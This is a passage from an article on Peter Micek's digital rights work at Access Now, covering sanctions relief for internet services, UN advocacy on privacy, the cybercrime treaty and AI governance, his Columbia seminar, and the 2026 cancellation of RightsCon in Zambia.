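In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, Access Now supported sanctions relief to keep Iranians online. A longer post in January 2023 called on governments, companies and civil society to work together to keep sanctions from damaging the rights they are meant to defend. In April 2023, the United States said it would amend the general licenses for internet communications in its sanctions programmes. This was the most significant of these changes because it applied to several programmes at once. In Crimea, relief had come only after people lost services.

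Sanctions exemptions do not always go far enough, though. In January 2025, weeks after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, Access Now joined the American Coalition for Syria and more than 160 other organisations in asking the US government to expand sanctions relief for Syria.

There is a good case for keeping sanctions strict. They work by putting pressure on their targets, and every exemption reduces that pressure. Security services use the same email, cloud storage and network equipment as everyone else, and fees may go to state-owned operators. Companies can also use exemptions to justify sales that have little to do with ordinary users. A loosely written permission for "communications technology" could include equipment like Sandvine's, which a government can use to block websites. And a government that wants its people offline can cut the connection itself, whatever the US government allows.

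Those are strong reasons to write exemptions narrowly, for example by allowing messaging services and security updates while excluding filtering equipment, but weaker reasons to have no exemptions. Officials usually have other ways to communicate, while a protester who loses a secure foreign app may not. Whether exemptions can separate the two depends on the product, and it is much harder with cloud hosting than with email.

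### Satellite internet

Micek's recent research covers sanctions and satellite internet, according to the Berkman Klein Center, with which he is affiliated. He therefore probably had a substantial part in *Holding space for human rights*, a publication on satellite internet governance that Access Now released under his name in February 2025. It deals with harms ranging from obstructed humanitarian aid to the use of people's own devices as weapons.

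Satellite services change the problem he had worked on since 2013, because a user with a dish can connect without the local operator. A government therefore can't impose a complete shutdown just by giving orders to the companies on the ground. But the user depends on a foreign company that can switch off coverage, and on the government that regulates that company. If that government imposes sanctions, the company may need a general license, as Google did in Crimea.

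## The United Nations, Columbia and RightsCon

Micek has followed negotiations at the United Nations since at least November 2014, when he co-wrote a post on a privacy resolution. The earliest dated use of his title "U.N. Policy Manager" is from 8 June 2021, when Access Now quoted him in a statement reproduced in humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Joint statement by U.N. rapporteurs emphasizes digital rights as "top priority"* (2021). He was already general counsel, so he has held both jobs since at least then.

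He shares the UN work with Laura O'Brien, one of the lawyers in the Togo case. She was Access Now's UN advocacy officer in 2021 and delivered one of its statements on AI in 2025.

### How Access Now gets a hearing

Only states can vote on a UN resolution or join a treaty. Access Now, a non-governmental organisation, is accredited by the UN's Economic and Social Council, so it can attend many meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak. Beyond that, it has to persuade others, so it looks for governments willing to propose its wording, gives evidence to the UN's independent experts and briefs delegates. It published a guide to digital rights for delegates in September 2022.

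In 2014, the UN General Assembly's human rights committee unanimously passed a resolution on privacy. Brazil and Germany had written the first version in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, and returned with a new text and more than 60 co-sponsors. Micek and his colleague Javier Pallero welcomed its language on remedies for victims and on companies' role in surveillance. They also noted that it did not specifically commit states to protecting users abroad, require surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, or call for an end to the bulk collection of metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when).

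The committee had also invited the Human Rights Council to consider appointing an expert on privacy, and Micek and Pallero promised that Access would keep pressing for one. The Council created the post within four months, in March 2015. Brazil and Germany probably deserve most of the credit.

### The Universal Periodic Review

The Universal Periodic Review examines each UN member state's human rights record about every five years, which gives outside groups a more regular opportunity to contribute. Posts listed under Micek's name between July 2018 and September 2020 describe Access Now's work on the reviews of at least twenty countries, including Yemen, Myanmar, Italy and New Zealand.

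For Iran's third review, in 2019, for example, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, a London-based free-expression group, submitted evidence of threats to access to information, data protection and freedom of expression. Access Now says its reports for these reviews cover a country's human rights obligations, what has changed since the last review, and current examples with evidence. The UN human rights office summarizes all such submissions for the other governments. Campaigners lobby those governments to raise particular points before they question the state under review and make recommendations. The state decides which recommendations to accept, and at its next review other governments can ask whether it carried them out.

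States face no penalty for ignoring the review's recommendations. Iran's review took place in November 2019, and later that month its government cut almost the whole country off from the internet during protests over fuel prices. The process gives campaigners a public record, including any promises the government made, which they can use in later campaigns and court cases. The post on Iran does not show who drafted the submission.

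### The cybercrime treaty and the Global Digital Compact

Access Now has wanted binding international law in some areas and resisted it in others. In January 2019 it called the first official draft of a treaty on business and human rights "a huge achievement", because such a treaty could make the recommendations in the UN Guiding Principles legally binding. It mostly tried to limit the harm from the UN cybercrime treaty, which Russia had proposed.

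Access Now says that in January 2024 it and more than 100 other organisations demanded that states amend the draft, under the title "Amend or reject". Human rights groups worried most about the treaty's breadth. A state could use the treaty to seek other countries' help in gathering electronic evidence about conduct that has little to do with hacking, including speech that the state treats as a serious crime. Access Now wrote to the negotiating states again on 7 August about the chair's proposal on the provisions still in dispute, and made an oral statement at the closing session.

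The negotiators approved the treaty that month, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. States kept the wide scope, so the duty to share evidence covers any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. They also included a general clause on human rights and allowed a state to refuse a request it believes is aimed at someone's political opinions. The right to refuse protects people only if the government receiving the request chooses to use it. The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

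States adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding political agreement, in September 2024. Access Now had joined a civil society brief on the compact that July, and in December it joined a statement on putting the compact into practice. In the compact, states agreed to refrain from internet shutdowns, which Access Now has long campaigned against. They also recognised the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to companies, engineers and campaigners as well as governments, as the main place to discuss how the internet is run. Access Now has since relied on that recognition, because campaigners have much less standing in most other UN meetings.

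In October 2023 Access Now and its partners called on the UN to reverse its decision to hold the forum's 2024 meeting in Saudi Arabia, because of the country's human rights record. The meeting still took place in Riyadh.

### Statements on AI

The earliest AI statement in Micek's archive concerns welfare. In October 2019 the UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, warned about governments digitising and automating benefits. Access Now urged governments to heed his call to build human rights protections into these systems. Micek's 2010 article on home visits covered a similar subject, but the archive lists the Access Now statement as a press release, and he may not have written it.

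In January 2021 a post listed under his name criticised the latest UN privacy resolution, a successor to the one he had written about in 2014. Access Now objected that states had missed a chance to respond firmly to the threats from AI, facial recognition and systemic racism. As in 2014, the complaint was that states had recognised a problem but had not committed to doing enough about it.

In the Compact, states had agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and by 2025 the UN was designing both and asking for views on them. Access Now's *Submission on Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 20 February, has no named author. O'Brien had presented its main points two days earlier, and Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2025) lists Micek only as a contact, alongside her.

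Access Now wanted a panel with a narrow job. It should collect scientific evidence on the effects of AI, from the social as well as the natural sciences, and should neither recommend policies nor aim for consensus. The submission's other main requests were:

- an open call for nominations, with published criteria, rules on conflicts of interest and an independent committee to choose the members;
- equal representation of governments, civil society, companies, academics and engineers, with priority for people from under-represented groups and regions;
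- a secretariat shared by several UN agencies, so that no single agency controlled the panel;
- at least two reports a year and consultations every quarter;
- a dialogue held under the Internet Governance Forum, with online participation and protection from reprisals for those who take part.

The panel's job would not be narrow in practice if it consulted the public four times a year, reported twice and worked with the long list of UN bodies that Access Now named. The submission also asked the panel to carry out human rights due diligence in line with the UN Guiding Principles. Companies carry out such due diligence on their own business, but a scientific panel has no products or customers. Presumably Access Now meant that the panel should use similar methods to study AI's effects on people's rights.

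The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, so Access Now got the open call it wanted but not the independent committee. The panel produces one summary report a year, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, as states and Access Now agreed from the start.

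Access Now lost the argument about where to hold the dialogue. States attached its first two annual sessions to other UN events, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 6 and 7 July as the dates of the Geneva session. Access Now had also asked for human rights to be the basis of the whole dialogue, but they are one theme among several on the agenda. In their submission, the Indian research centre CCG and the Global Network Initiative worked from a list of seven themes that also included AI safety, capacity-building and open-source software (CCG and GNI, 2026).

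### Columbia and other appointments

Micek teaches many of the same subjects at Columbia, though his biographies do not include the date of his appointment. His course is a three-credit seminar that met in person on Wednesdays from 5:10 to 7 pm in spring 2026.

According to Columbia University's *Internet Governance and Human Rights* (2026), students learn how internet and mobile networks work, which national and global bodies make the rules, and how regulation affects people and economies. Topics include surveillance, net neutrality, the domain name system, AI, disinformation, digital identity, shutdowns and intermediary liability (a platform's legal responsibility for what its users post). The course presents international human rights as a foundation for policy, as Access Now does at the UN.

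Students write a reflection paper, a midterm policy memo and a final policy brief, and run an in-class event in which they play governments, companies and other interested groups. All 25 places were taken on 8 January 2026. By July, Columbia University listed 14 students for the same session, so at least 11 had dropped the course or never started it.

UN Global Compact lists Micek as an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and a member of the advisory board of the University of Oklahoma's Center for International Business and Human Rights. He used to sit on the World Economic Forum's council on the future of cybersecurity.

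### RightsCon

Micek's main responsibility for RightsCon is legal risk, and a separate team runs the event. He has also spoken publicly about the conference as Access Now's UN manager. In June 2021, holders of nine UN human rights mandates took part in RightsCon and issued a joint statement, the third year in a row that UN experts had done so. They criticised the secrecy with which governments and companies remove content, and warned against rushing out digital vaccine certificates without safeguards. Micek welcomed the statement as a reminder to states and the tech sector to reach the people most affected. The conference is therefore also a way for Access Now to influence the UN, because experts hear from campaigners there and can use what they learn in their official work.

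### The cancellation in Zambia

RightsCon 2026 was due to open in Lusaka on 5 May, with more than 2,600 people attending in person and 1,100 online. Access Now had promised in 2023 to bring the conference back to Africa. It had signed an agreement with Zambia's Ministry of Technology and Science, and the government endorsed the event in a press release on 26 April.

The next day, according to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), the ministry called to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants planned to attend. Soon afterwards, immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the conference was off. On the evening of 28 April, state-owned media announced that the government had "postponed" it. Access Now asked for an urgent meeting but never got one. The ministry's first official letter arrived over WhatsApp on 29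 April.

Access Now learned informally from several sources that the actual conditions were to moderate certain topics and exclude some communities, including the Taiwanese participants, even from online sessions. It refused. It also considered postponing an event of that size impossible, so the government's "postponement" was in effect a cancellation.

Zambia's public explanation changed over the following weeks. *Zambia cancels world's largest digital rights conference after pressure from Chinese government* (Pongweni, 2026) reported that the technology minister, Felix Mutati, first cited pending security clearances for some speakers and participants. A day later Thabo Kawana, a senior official at the information ministry, said the government needed fuller disclosure of the themes to be discussed, and the ministry's letter also cited "national values". In late May, Kawana conceded to Heard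 (2026), in *RightsCon*, that "diplomatic sensitivities" had also played a part, but denied that outside pressure drove Zambia's decisions.

China appears to have given no public explanation. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Reuters (Satter, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) called Zambia's reasons "flimsy" and referred to "possible" interference by the Chinese government.

Access Now's claim therefore rests largely on a phone call that nobody else can check. Lingua Sinica's *China's Long Arm in Lusaka* quotes Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, who complained that human rights groups had blamed China without providing evidence. The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa called Chinese pressure an "excuse". He told Heard that parliament, next door to the venue, was about to consider some 70 bills, several of them repressive. He said the government did not want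 thousands of human rights campaigners there to denounce the bills before the August elections.

Sishuwa's explanation is plausible but does not account well for the timing, since the government presumably knew the parliamentary timetable when it endorsed the conference on 26 April. "National values" is not a convincing reason either. Gbenga Sesan of the Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group, pointed out that Zambia had hosted and supported a similar forum in 2025, which included sessions on the rights of sexual minorities.

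China had a motive and leverage. That April it had pressed three countries to refuse Taiwan's president passage through their airspace, and Zambia had announced a $1.5 billion power deal with a Chinese state-owned company. China had also helped pay for the conference centre, with a grant of $30 million according to The Strategist's *From protest to silence* (2026). Kawana's admission about diplomacy also fits Access Now's account better than a purely domestic explanation. In the most recent analysis, *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (2026), Li treats Chinese pressure and domestic politics as working together, which is probably right. Chinese objections may have triggered the cancellation, and a government nervous about its critics had little reason to resist them.

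The published accounts do not mention Micek. The RightsCon and Access Now team signed the statement of 1 May, and two of his colleagues, Nikki Gladstone and Bridget Andere, answered questions for Heard's *Censored in Lusaka* (2026). Given his job, he probably advised on the decision, but what he advised is unknown.

The UN's expert on freedom of assembly, Gina Romero, called the cancellation an attack on rights and freedoms and warned that it set a precedent for international civil society meetings elsewhere. Access Now asked its community what to do next and received more than 1,400 replies. On 7 July, RightsCon (2026) announced a smaller programme for the rest of the year, with support from the Internet Society and Sweden's development agency. The programme was to begin on 22 September with a 24-hour online summit, which participants could attend for free or for whatever they chose to pay.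 On its registration page, RightsCon (2026) advertised more than 50 sessions, compared with more than 500 in the Lusaka programme.
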